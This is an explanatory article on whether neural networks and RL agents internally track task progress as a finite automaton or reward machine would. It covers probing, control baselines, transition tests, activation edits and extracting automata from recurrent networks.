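# Do neural agents track task progress internally, as an automaton would?

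## Automata, reward machines and what it means to track a task

Many tasks come in stages, and the right next action depends on which stages are already complete. A robot that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office should head for the coffee machine first and then for the office, even if it passes through the same corridor both times. A standard way to keep track of this in computer science is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves from state to state as it reads input symbols. Three states are enough for the coffee task.

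A neural network trained on such a task usually has no built-in variable of this kind. Training adjusts the network's weights until its behaviour earns reward or matches examples, and any record of progress has to form in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and action. Researchers have tested sequence models, game-playing agents and robot policies to see whether such a record forms and whether it changes as an automaton's state does. The answer affects what we can expect an agent to do when a task is longer than in training or its steps come in a different order, and what we can infer about the goals it has learned.

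### The coffee task

The coffee task is a stock example in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent moves up, down, left or right on a 12 by 9 grid and observes its position. The agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's worked episode, the agent starts in cell (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back right, and goes down twice to the office at (4,4).

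Suppose a second agent starts in the same cell and goes down twice. Its last move, down from (4,5) to (4,4), is also the last move of the successful episode. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation, the action and the resulting situation, so it must give both agents the same reward for that move, even though only the first has coffee.

Splitting the reward over several moves does not help. For the empty-handed trip to earn nothing in total, the rewards for its two downward moves must add up to zero (ignoring any discount for later rewards). The whole reward for a delivery then has to come from the step left and the step back right. An agent could collect that reward repeatedly by moving back and forth between the two cells, without ever visiting the office. So the coffee task needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on the history. More generally, *On the Expressivity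 of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that each of three general types of task includes cases that no Markovian reward expresses.

Choosing actions has the same problem. The successful agent visits cell (4,6) twice and must go left the first time and down the second. A fixed rule from position to action picks the same move both times, so it either delivers nothing or keeps returning to the coffee machine forever. Such a rule could work only if the layout had a route that never crossed the same cell twice, and then position alone would determine the stage of the task.

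The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the simplest case, in which an agent is rewarded only the first time a goal becomes true. One extra bit is enough to record whether the goal has been true before. The paper's other examples are more practical, such as a care robot that earns reward if a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

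### Reward machines and automata

A reward machine packages this extra information as a finite automaton that reads events in the environment and pays reward according to its current state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by these parts:

- a finite set of states, with one start state and, where the task can end, some terminal states;
- a transition rule, which takes the current state and the events of the moment and returns the next state;
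- a reward rule, which fixes the reward to pay in each state (in the simple version, a number for each combination of state and events).

A separate labelling function turns each step in the environment into the set of events that the reward machine reads. On the grid, stepping onto the coffee machine produces the event "coffee", stepping into the office produces "office", and most steps produce no events.

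For the coffee task, the three states are "no coffee", "carrying" and "delivered". The machine starts in "no coffee" and stays there until it reads "coffee", which moves it to "carrying". It stays there until it reads "office", which moves it to "delivered", gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also place fragile decorations on the grid, and breaking one ends the episode without reward.) The successful episode runs as follows.

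| Move | Cell reached | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4,6) | none | no coffee | |
| left | (3,6) | coffee | carrying | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | none | carrying | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | none | carrying | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | office | delivered | 1 |

For the agent that goes straight down, the machine is still in "no coffee" when it reads "office", so the same final move earns a reward of 0. The reward is now a function of position and machine state, so it is Markovian over that pair. Standard learning methods apply again if the agent has access to both. The construction is general. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) turns each condition for reward, written as a logical formula, into the smallest equivalent automaton and adds that automaton's state to the environment state. A reward machine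 can give a reward for every third visit to a room, but it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits because it has only finitely many states.

A reward machine without its rewards is a semiautomaton, which has a set of states, a set of input symbols and a transition rule. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) write the rule as $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, so the new state $q_t$ depends only on the previous state and the latest symbol $\sigma_t$. A finite automaton adds outputs or, in the simplest case, a set of accepting states, and it accepts an input sequence that leads to one of them.

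The smallest interesting example is the parity automaton. It has two states, even and odd, and two symbols, 0 and 1. A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Parity is harder to track than the automaton's size suggests, because changing any one symbol, however long ago, changes the present state. In the coffee machine, by contrast, the event "coffee" takes both "no coffee" and "carrying" to "carrying", so whatever came before no longer matters. Automata in which no symbol sends two different states to the same state are called permutation automata, and parity is the standard example.

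### When two histories deserve the same state

The coffee task has three states because two histories share a state exactly when every continuation has the same outcome after one as after the other. On a grid, the smallest Markovian version of a task, as Thiébaux and colleagues construct it, also requires the two histories to end in the same cell.

If we consider only the events, the agent is no better or worse off after "office, office" than at the start, so the two histories share a state. The continuation "office" earns a reward after "coffee" but not at the start, so those two histories need different states. The continuation "coffee, office" separates the start from a finished delivery, after which nothing earns a reward. No continuation makes a further distinction, so there are three states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this to automata that accept or reject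 sequences. If grouping together the histories that no continuation distinguishes gives finitely many groups, the smallest automaton for the task has exactly one state per group.

A network can fail the criterion in two ways, and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) measures both. It tests whether a model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and whether the model identifies the continuations that distinguish two sequences when they lead to different states.

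Merging too much is the worse mistake. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* that once a finite memory has merged two histories, they stay merged under every continuation they share. An agent that fails to register picking up the coffee cannot recover that fact from memory later and has to find out from its environment. Harmless merging, however, can greatly reduce the number of states. In one of their test problems, it reduces 216 raw states to 25 without changing the best achievable value.

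The states needed to assign a reward may differ from those an agent needs to obtain it. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, describe a set of rooms in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie is itself an event, so a machine with no useful memory can assign the reward correctly. Acting well takes three states, which record whether to press the button, look in the blue room or go to the green one. A machine with four states records everything needed to predict the next observation. All three machines define the same reward, so anyone looking for the task state inside an agent has to specify which machine they mean. The sensible choice is one that keeps what matters for the agent's next decisions.

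### How a network can carry the past

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Its update, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$ for an input $u_t$, has the same form as an automaton's transition rule, except that the state is a vector of real numbers instead of one of a finite set of states. A recurrent network can therefore simulate any semiautomaton whose transition rule $g$ can represent, but its architecture does not require it to.

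A transformer, by contrast, has access to the whole input, and its attention layers combine information from many positions at once. Liu and colleagues show that one layer can be enough to compute parity. Attention adds up the 1s, and the rest of the layer works out whether the sum is odd. A computation like this, which takes far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols, is called a shortcut solution, and it may be exact. With a shortcut, the network can recompute the task state at each position from the inputs so far instead of carrying it from step to step.

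### Succeeding without tracking

An agent that completes the coffee task every time may still have no internal record of which stage of the task it has reached, because it could succeed in at least four other ways.

An agent doesn't need to remember its progress when its current observation shows the state of the task. If a robot's camera has the cup in view, the robot can look instead of remembering where the cup is. This is the normal case in robotics. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies manipulation tasks by the smallest number of past observations that an optimal policy must retain, and finds that most existing benchmarks target tasks where that number is zero. Even LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, keeps all the relevant information visible throughout. One of the tasks in *RMBench* requires the robot to retain one past observation. The robot moves a block to the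 centre, presses a button and must then return the block to the pad it came from. Success shows that the agent has retained information only in tasks like this one.

**The agent leaves marks in the world.** A reader who folds down the corner of a page does not need to remember the page number. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. It proves that at least one entry can be removed from any history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation. In the paper's navigation experiments, a simple learner with 16 weights per action and a visible path to the goal collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The experimenters drew that path, but in another version the path forms as the agent moves.

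Elapsed time can be a proxy for the task state. If every training episode starts in the same cell and the agent always has the coffee after its first move, it can track whether it has made that move instead of whether it is carrying the coffee. The proxy fails when something delays the agent, because elapsed time then no longer matches the task state. The agent may not need an internal clock to use this proxy. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) describes an agent without internal memory that measured intervals with a stereotyped pattern of movements, which it could read back from its surroundings.

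A measure of task progress, like an agent, can track elapsed time instead of the task. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, look for "task progress" inside a robot policy and define it as the fraction of the episode remaining. Halfway through a recording, that fraction is one half whether or not the robot is holding the cup.

**An agent can earn the reward by repeating a fixed sequence of actions.** On the grid, "left, right, down, down" works every time, even if the agent observes nothing. Atari games are deterministic too, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this by repeating the best run it has found so far. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. The remedy was to make the console repeat the previous action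 instead of the chosen one with a probability of 25 per cent. With this change, the Brute's score in *Asterix* fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. An agent that follows a fixed sequence must still keep its place in it, so this case is close to using a clock.

### Three claims

"The agent tracks the task" can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

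1. *Read-out.* A probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on the network's activations, can recover the task state.
2. *Update.* The recovered state changes as the automaton's state would: it moves on "coffee", stays put on irrelevant events, and does so for sequences unlike those in training.
3. *Use.* The agent's behaviour depends on that internal variable.

The read-out claim is the easiest to establish and the weakest. A probe will score well on ordinary episodes if the cup is in the camera image or a clock runs in step with the stages. Testing the update claim requires episodes in which these proxies don't match the task state, such as one in which the agent visits the office first or has to wait at the coffee machine. A clock fails in such episodes, but a visible cup may still reveal the correct stage, so a correct update counts as memory only if the observation also hides the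 stage.

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three similar levels. A variable is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still reads it correctly after a change to the inputs on which the variable depends. It is steerable if editing the activations changes the agent's actions as a real change in the variable would. Strong decodability is close to the update claim but weaker, because it does not require the state to follow a transition rule over a whole sequence.

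Testing whether an agent uses the variable requires an intervention, in which one edits the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the edited variable predicts. If the agent uses the variable, setting it to "carrying" when the agent's hands are empty should make the agent set off for the office. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, also separates this test from probing, and uses "recovers the state" to mean only that a linear probe can read the state from the network. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the agent may ignore the variable or may rely on a second copy of the same information, in other activations or in its camera image, that the edit did not change.

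## How to test whether a network holds the task state

The easiest test is a linear probe, which doesn't change the network. The experimenter runs the network on many episodes and records its activations and the automaton's true state at every step. For each state, the probe learns one weighted sum of the activations, and it predicts the state with the largest sum. The experimenter judges the probe only by its accuracy on new episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are so alike that the probe could otherwise score well by recognizing the episode.

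### Probe recovery

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because always guessing the commonest state may already be right most of the time. Allchin therefore reports probe recovery, the share of the possible gain over that guess that the probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If even and odd each make up half the steps in a parity task, an accuracy of 0.80 gives a recovery of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If one state makes up three quarters of the steps, the same accuracy gives a recovery of only 0.20.

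The probe's score also depends on which episodes are used, since an agent may spend most of its time in a few states. Allchin probed agents on 153 hidden automata, first on the agents' own episodes and then on random play. Ten automata that had passed a recovery threshold of 0.5 on the agents' own episodes fell below it on random play, and four that had been below it passed.

High recovery shows that a weighted sum of the activations can separate the states. But the activations may encode something correlated with the state, such as the next action, instead of the state itself. In cell (4,6) of the coffee task, the agent goes left if its hands are empty and down if it is carrying coffee, so a probe trained on that cell cannot distinguish "carrying" from "about to go down".

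Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found this confusion in language models that reasoned in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activations just before a model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 23.4 per cent. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 18.6 per cent. Another model, tested on different questions with a different probe, showed the opposite pattern, so the next output is not always easier to decode than the final answer. Still, anyone who decodes a task state should also train a probe for the next action and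 compare the two.

Low recovery may mean that the state is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. Han and colleagues tested their probe by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of the full strength. The model could still store the answer in a different form that the probe misses.

### What a probe score has to beat

A probe on the raw observation shows how much of the score is achievable without memory. The successful coffee episode from the previous section has five moments, counting the start. The agent is in "no coffee" once, in "carrying" three times and in "delivered" once, so the majority rate is 0.60. Position determines the state except in cell (4,6), which the agent visits once in each of two states. A probe that sees only the position is right four times out of five, so its recovery is 0.50. This baseline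 matters most for agents that see nearly everything relevant, such as those that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

A probe given only the step number does even better on this episode, with a recovery of 1.00. If every episode follows the same route, no score based on the network's activations can show that the network tracks the task rather than the time.

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this happens when probes predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these random assignments, so the probe could succeed only by memorizing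 each word's tag.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Cutting the small network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

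*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of these control tasks. They give a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorization, whereas a real tagger has to decide in each sentence whether the word is a noun or a verb. The objection is fair, so a control task should resemble the suspected shortcut, which for task states is usually position in the sequence.

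*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls of this kind. One gives all hidden states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves what the position predicts about the label but removes any other link between the hidden state and the label. All 50 of the study's main probes outperformed the second control. If coffee episodes all followed one route, however, every episode would have the same label at each step, so shuffling would change nothing. The probe and its control would then score the same, showing that the step number alone could account for the probe's score.

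An untrained network of the same design is another useful baseline, because even random weights pass some information about the input on to the activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* describes transformers trained to predict the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. A linear probe identifies the taxi's current intersection 91 to 99 per cent of the time in the trained transformers and 10 per cent of the time in an untrained one, so training accounts for most of the probe's accuracy.

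### Separating progress from elapsed time

If time and progress always go together in a set of episodes, no control can separate them, so the episodes themselves have to vary. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) show how to arrange this in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*. They trained 13 mice on a maze of nine platforms in a 3 by 3 grid. Water became available at four platforms in turn, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and then at *a* again. The four platforms changed from task to task, but the loop stayed the same. Experienced mice learned the loop. On the first trial of a new task, they took the shortest path from *d* back to *a* more often than chance, although they had not yet made that trip in that task.

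El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice. They defined progress as the share of the time between two rewards that has passed. Some trips take longer than others, so the same number of seconds can correspond to different amounts of progress. Four seconds after a reward, a mouse is in the middle third of a nine-second trip but still in the first third of a fifteen-second one. A neuron that tracks progress stretches its activity over the longer trip, while a neuron that tracks time fires after the same number of seconds on both.

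To separate the two statistically, they predicted each neuron's firing on one leg of one task from its average firing at each level of progress on all the other legs and tasks. The regression also included time since the last reward, distance from it, speed and acceleration as competing explanations. The result also had to beat controls in which they shifted the neuron's record in time by a random amount. This is a fairer control than scrambling the order of the time points, because a shift keeps the smooth rise and fall of the neuron's activity and breaks only its alignment with behaviour. By these criteria, 74 per cent of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward.

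This is strong evidence against a simple clock, though the regression rules out only simple relations with time and distance. It concerns progress within a leg, which restarts after each reward, and not which leg the mouse is on. Many neurons also preferred one leg, and 78 per cent of these kept their preference when the same task returned later in the day. In a new task, only 24 per cent kept it, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

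The neurons still tracked the sequence. Many fired at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step, such as collecting water at platform 6, whichever leg that step belonged to in the current task. A probe trained to read "second leg" in one task would probably fail in the next, even though the recordings contain that information. The same could happen with a neural network, so if a probe fails to transfer, the network may be using a different variable from the one the experimenter chose.

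### The transition test

A probe can be accurate on average and still miss the moments when the state changes. The transition test checks each step separately. It compares $\hat{q}_t$, the state the probe decodes after step $t$, with $\delta(\hat{q}_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, the state the automaton's rule gives for the previous decoded state and the latest symbol. In the coffee task, a decoded "no coffee" should change to "carrying" after the event "coffee" and remain "no coffee" after the event "office".

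Each combination of state and symbol needs its own score, because an average over all steps can hide a broken probe. In the coffee episode, a probe that always output "carrying" would match the rule on three of the four moves, since most events leave that state unchanged. The decoded states also have to be correct, because a parity probe with its two labels swapped would match the rule perfectly while giving the wrong state every time.

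Even a perfect result does not show how the network computes the new state. It may update the old state, or it may compute the new one from the whole input, as a transformer with a shortcut solution does. Overwriting the old state before the next symbol arrives can distinguish the two.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested for this in a taxi transformer trained on random walks through the streets. They first found a direction in its activations for each intersection. Then they inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a move and measured which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The transformer also seems to keep a running estimate of its position, since erasing its record of past positions made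 the current intersection harder to decode, while erasing the past moves did not. This is good evidence that the transformer updates its state from the previous state and the latest move, as an automaton would, though the insertion test covers only one move at a time.

### Testing behaviour without looking inside

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tests a model using only its outputs. The test is based on the Myhill–Nerode criterion that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. For the taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and a continuation is a sequence of further turns. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01.

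*Compression* measures whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. The experimenter takes two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, samples 30 continuations after one route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them.

*Distinction* measures whether the model separates histories that lead to different states. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second, and $D_m$ the set that the model accepts after the first but not after the second. Let $B$ and $B_m$ contain only those members of each set that reveal the difference at their last turn and no earlier. Then

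$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Two equivalent histories have no real differences, so the compression score uses precision alone.

Long continuations matter because the next move alone is too easy to get right. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and can legally choose any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The taxi transformers show a similar gap between their results on easy and demanding tests.

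| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores go with fragile behaviour. The model trained on shortest paths produced 99 per cent valid routes, but only 69 per cent when random detours replaced 1 per cent of its turns. The model trained on random walks still produced 97 per cent valid routes when detours replaced half of its turns. Transformers trained on the board game Othello differed in the same way. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

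The results depend on the threshold, however. For the model trained on random walks, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.000001 raises compression from 0.16 to 0.99 but lowers distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. At 0.0001, this model does fairly well on every measure, scoring 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. The two models trained on shortest paths score below 0.5 on both distinction measures at every threshold tested, so the choice of threshold does not explain their failures.

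A low compression score also doesn't show that the model started with the wrong state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The correct intersection was decodable after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The signal for the true position weakened later, on long continuations unlike the training data, and similar intersections interfered with it. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the intersection remained decodable after both routes in 99.8 per cent of cases.

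So compression tests whether a model behaves consistently throughout the continuation, which takes more than starting in the right state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once raises its compression score on the taxi task. That gain could come from a better record of the state or from steadier behaviour on long routes. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is best supported for the model trained on random walks, because the two models trained on shortest paths also fail on distinction and may well have poorer maps.

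### Editing the activations

An intervention tests whether the agent uses the state that a probe finds. In the coffee task, one would find the direction in the activations that separates "no coffee" from "carrying", shift the activations along it toward "carrying" while the agent stands empty-handed in cell (4,6), and check whether the agent goes down instead of left. The test only works in cells where reaching the coffee machine and reaching the office require different moves, because elsewhere even a perfect edit would not change the agent's move.

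Any large edit may change what a network does, so the standard control is a norm-matched random edit, which has the same length but a random direction. In seven agents that Allchin had trained with an extra loss for predicting the hidden state, edits along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases. Norm-matched random edits did so in 0 to 21 per cent, which shows that the effect depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size.

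A successful edit may have changed the next action directly instead of the task state. Repeating the edit in different cells can distinguish the two. An edit that sets the state to "carrying" should send the agent down from a cell above the office and right from a cell to the left of it, whereas an edit that inserts "go down" would produce the same move in both. The agent's later actions should also match the automaton. An agent edited back to "no coffee" should return to the machine and, once it reads "coffee", set off for the office again.

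Beckmann and colleagues ran a test of the first kind on the taxi transformer. They changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next turn would reach the destination from there. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn in at least one situation. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but the correct turn depends on both the new position and the destination, so an edit that always favoured the same turn could not explain the result.

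Failed edits are common and have many possible causes. The probe may have found the state at a point in the network where it no longer affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. An experimenter who edited only the last layer, where the probe worked best, would have wrongly concluded that the model does not use these activations. A progress signal in robot policies, discussed in a later section, is also easy to decode but does not steer the robot.

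The network may also undo the edit. The taxi transformer can recover from a brief error about its position by using its record of earlier positions, so a change at one step may disappear by the next.

A useful check for a recurrent agent is to replace its whole hidden state with one from an episode in which it stood in the same cell with coffee in hand. If the agent still does not head for the office, it must be taking the task state from its current observation. If it does head there, it uses its hidden state, and the narrower edit missed part of what it uses. A failed edit shows very little without some check that the method can change behaviour at all. Han and colleagues tried to steer their language models' answers, but the method failed its own check, so they drew no conclusion about whether the models use the signal.

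## How recurrent networks learn finite automata

A recurrent network runs an automaton if its hidden vectors form clusters that represent the automaton's states and its update moves vectors from each cluster to the correct next one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also compares hidden states to automaton states, but notes that a network may have infinitely many of them. The architecture doesn't force a vector to stay inside its cluster, so a small error at one step can grow at the next.

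Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prevented this by setting the weights by hand. Their network has one neuron per automaton state, which is close to 1 if the automaton is in that state and close to 0 if not, and an extra neuron for the answer. For each transition, a weight of strength $H$ lets the neuron for the old state switch on the neuron for the new one when the right symbol arrives. Ignoring the small contributions of other neurons, a neuron with value $x$ passes on the value

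$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x - 1/2)}}.$$

With a weight strength of $H = 7$, a value that has dropped to 0.70 recovers to 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96 over the next four steps. With $H = 3$, it falls to 0.65, 0.61, 0.58 and eventually to 0.5, where it no longer indicates whether the automaton is in the corresponding state. The value recovers only if $H$ is above 4, and large automata need stronger weights. Omlin and Giles encoded a random automaton with 100 states and ran the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made no errors once $H$ exceeded 6.3.

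### Automata extracted from trained networks

Trained networks come with no such guarantee, and in the early 1990s researchers began to look for automata inside them. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks of 6 and 10 neurons on strings from a random 10-state automaton that the researchers had not seen. They divided each neuron's range into a few equal parts, treated every combination of parts as a possible state and recorded which combination followed which. Then they merged equivalent states. Different divisions gave different automata, so they chose the small one that came up most often, which matched the original automaton exactly.

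The networks themselves misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually fewer than 1 per cent. Giles and colleagues suggest that small errors add up as a network reads a long string, which cannot happen in an automaton. But Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained some networks that recognized strings of any length correctly.

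Dividing up every neuron's range is impractical for larger networks, because splitting the ranges of 50 neurons into two parts each gives $2^{50}$ combinations. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which is answered by running the network. The second is whether an automaton proposed by L\* matches the network.

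Nobody can check exactly whether the automaton from L\* matches the network, so Weiss and colleagues build a second, coarser automaton by partitioning the network's hidden vectors. They search for a string on which the two automata disagree and run the network on it to see which one is wrong. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, they return the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, they split one of its cells and compare the automata again.

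Weiss and colleagues tested their extraction method on nine networks that had learned random 10-state automata. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. Each automaton agreed with its network on at least 99.8 per cent of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. The older method often produced automata with more than 60,000 states for the same networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

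The search for counterexamples also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues found such cases often, so a perfect test score is weak evidence that a network has learned the intended automaton. A successful extraction is stronger evidence, but mainly about the network's behaviour, because L\* produces the smallest automaton consistent with the network's outputs, and the network may arrange its hidden vectors quite differently.

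In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 random languages whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They then used probes to try to read the automaton's state from the hidden vector. Linear probes did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the number of states increased.

The probe's accuracy rose quickly when Michalenko and colleagues let it treat a few states as one. Merging states always makes classification easier, so they compared their merges with random ones, which raised accuracy less. The merged states often had something in common. In a network trained on simple email addresses, for example, the automaton reads a run of the letters a to d in both merged states, but at different places in the address.

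For any two states of a minimal automaton, the automaton accepts some continuation from one and rejects it from the other, so a network that classified every string correctly could not give both states the same hidden vector. This result therefore means that either the networks misclassified some strings unlike the 1,000 in their training sets, or they represented the states differently in a way that the probes did not detect.

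### How a network learns parity

The extraction studies mostly examined trained networks. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) followed the automaton as it formed during training. The main task was streaming parity, in which the network must report the parity of a string of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to 10 symbols. Its error fell to zero on these strings and on longer ones of up to 10,000 symbols.

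At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton in which two strings lead to the same state if they produce the same hidden vector. At first, the network's small random weights gave only a few states. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which means the network had memorized the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in the number of states when a small network learned a four-state automaton.

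Once the automaton is finite, it determines the network's behaviour on strings of every length. If the training strings use every transition and the network answers every string correctly, then each transition on a 1 flips the parity and each transition on a 0 preserves it, so the network must also be right on all longer strings. In the experiment, the error on long strings stayed high while the network memorized the short ones. The error then fell suddenly at all lengths at once.

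Gradient descent, the training method, only reduces the error on the training strings and does not directly make two hidden vectors equal. Van Rossem and Saxe propose that the vectors move together because of continuity, meaning that nearby vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings require the same outputs from then on, but the network answers correctly only after the first. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first's improves the answer.

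To make this precise, they consider two nearby hidden vectors and the $N$ continuations that follow both strings in the training data. They assume that the network is flexible enough to adjust the vectors and the outputs freely, and approximate the outputs as linear functions of the vectors. Gradient descent then brings the squared distance between the vectors to

$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

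$B$ measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two strings. It is zero only if the outputs agree for every continuation in the training data, which is the Myhill–Nerode criterion restricted to those continuations. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with $N$ and with how sharply the network's initial outputs differ between the two vectors.

If $A = -3$ and $B = 0$, the final distance is zero and the strings merge into one state. If $A = 2$ and $B = 0$, then $d^2 = 2$, so the strings stay apart although nothing requires it. If $A = -3$ and $B = 2$, then $d^2 = 1$, because the strings need different outputs. Merging therefore requires $B = 0$ and $A < 0$. For equivalent strings, van Rossem and Saxe estimate the condition on $A$ as roughly

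$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, $m$ is the length of the shorter string and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between two vectors at each step, and it is below 1 if the initial weights are small. Merging thus needs long enough strings, enough data and small enough initial weights.

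The experimental results are consistent with all of this. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two strings required the same outputs after every continuation. Pairs that included a very short string did not merge, and neither did some equivalent pairs of longer strings. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

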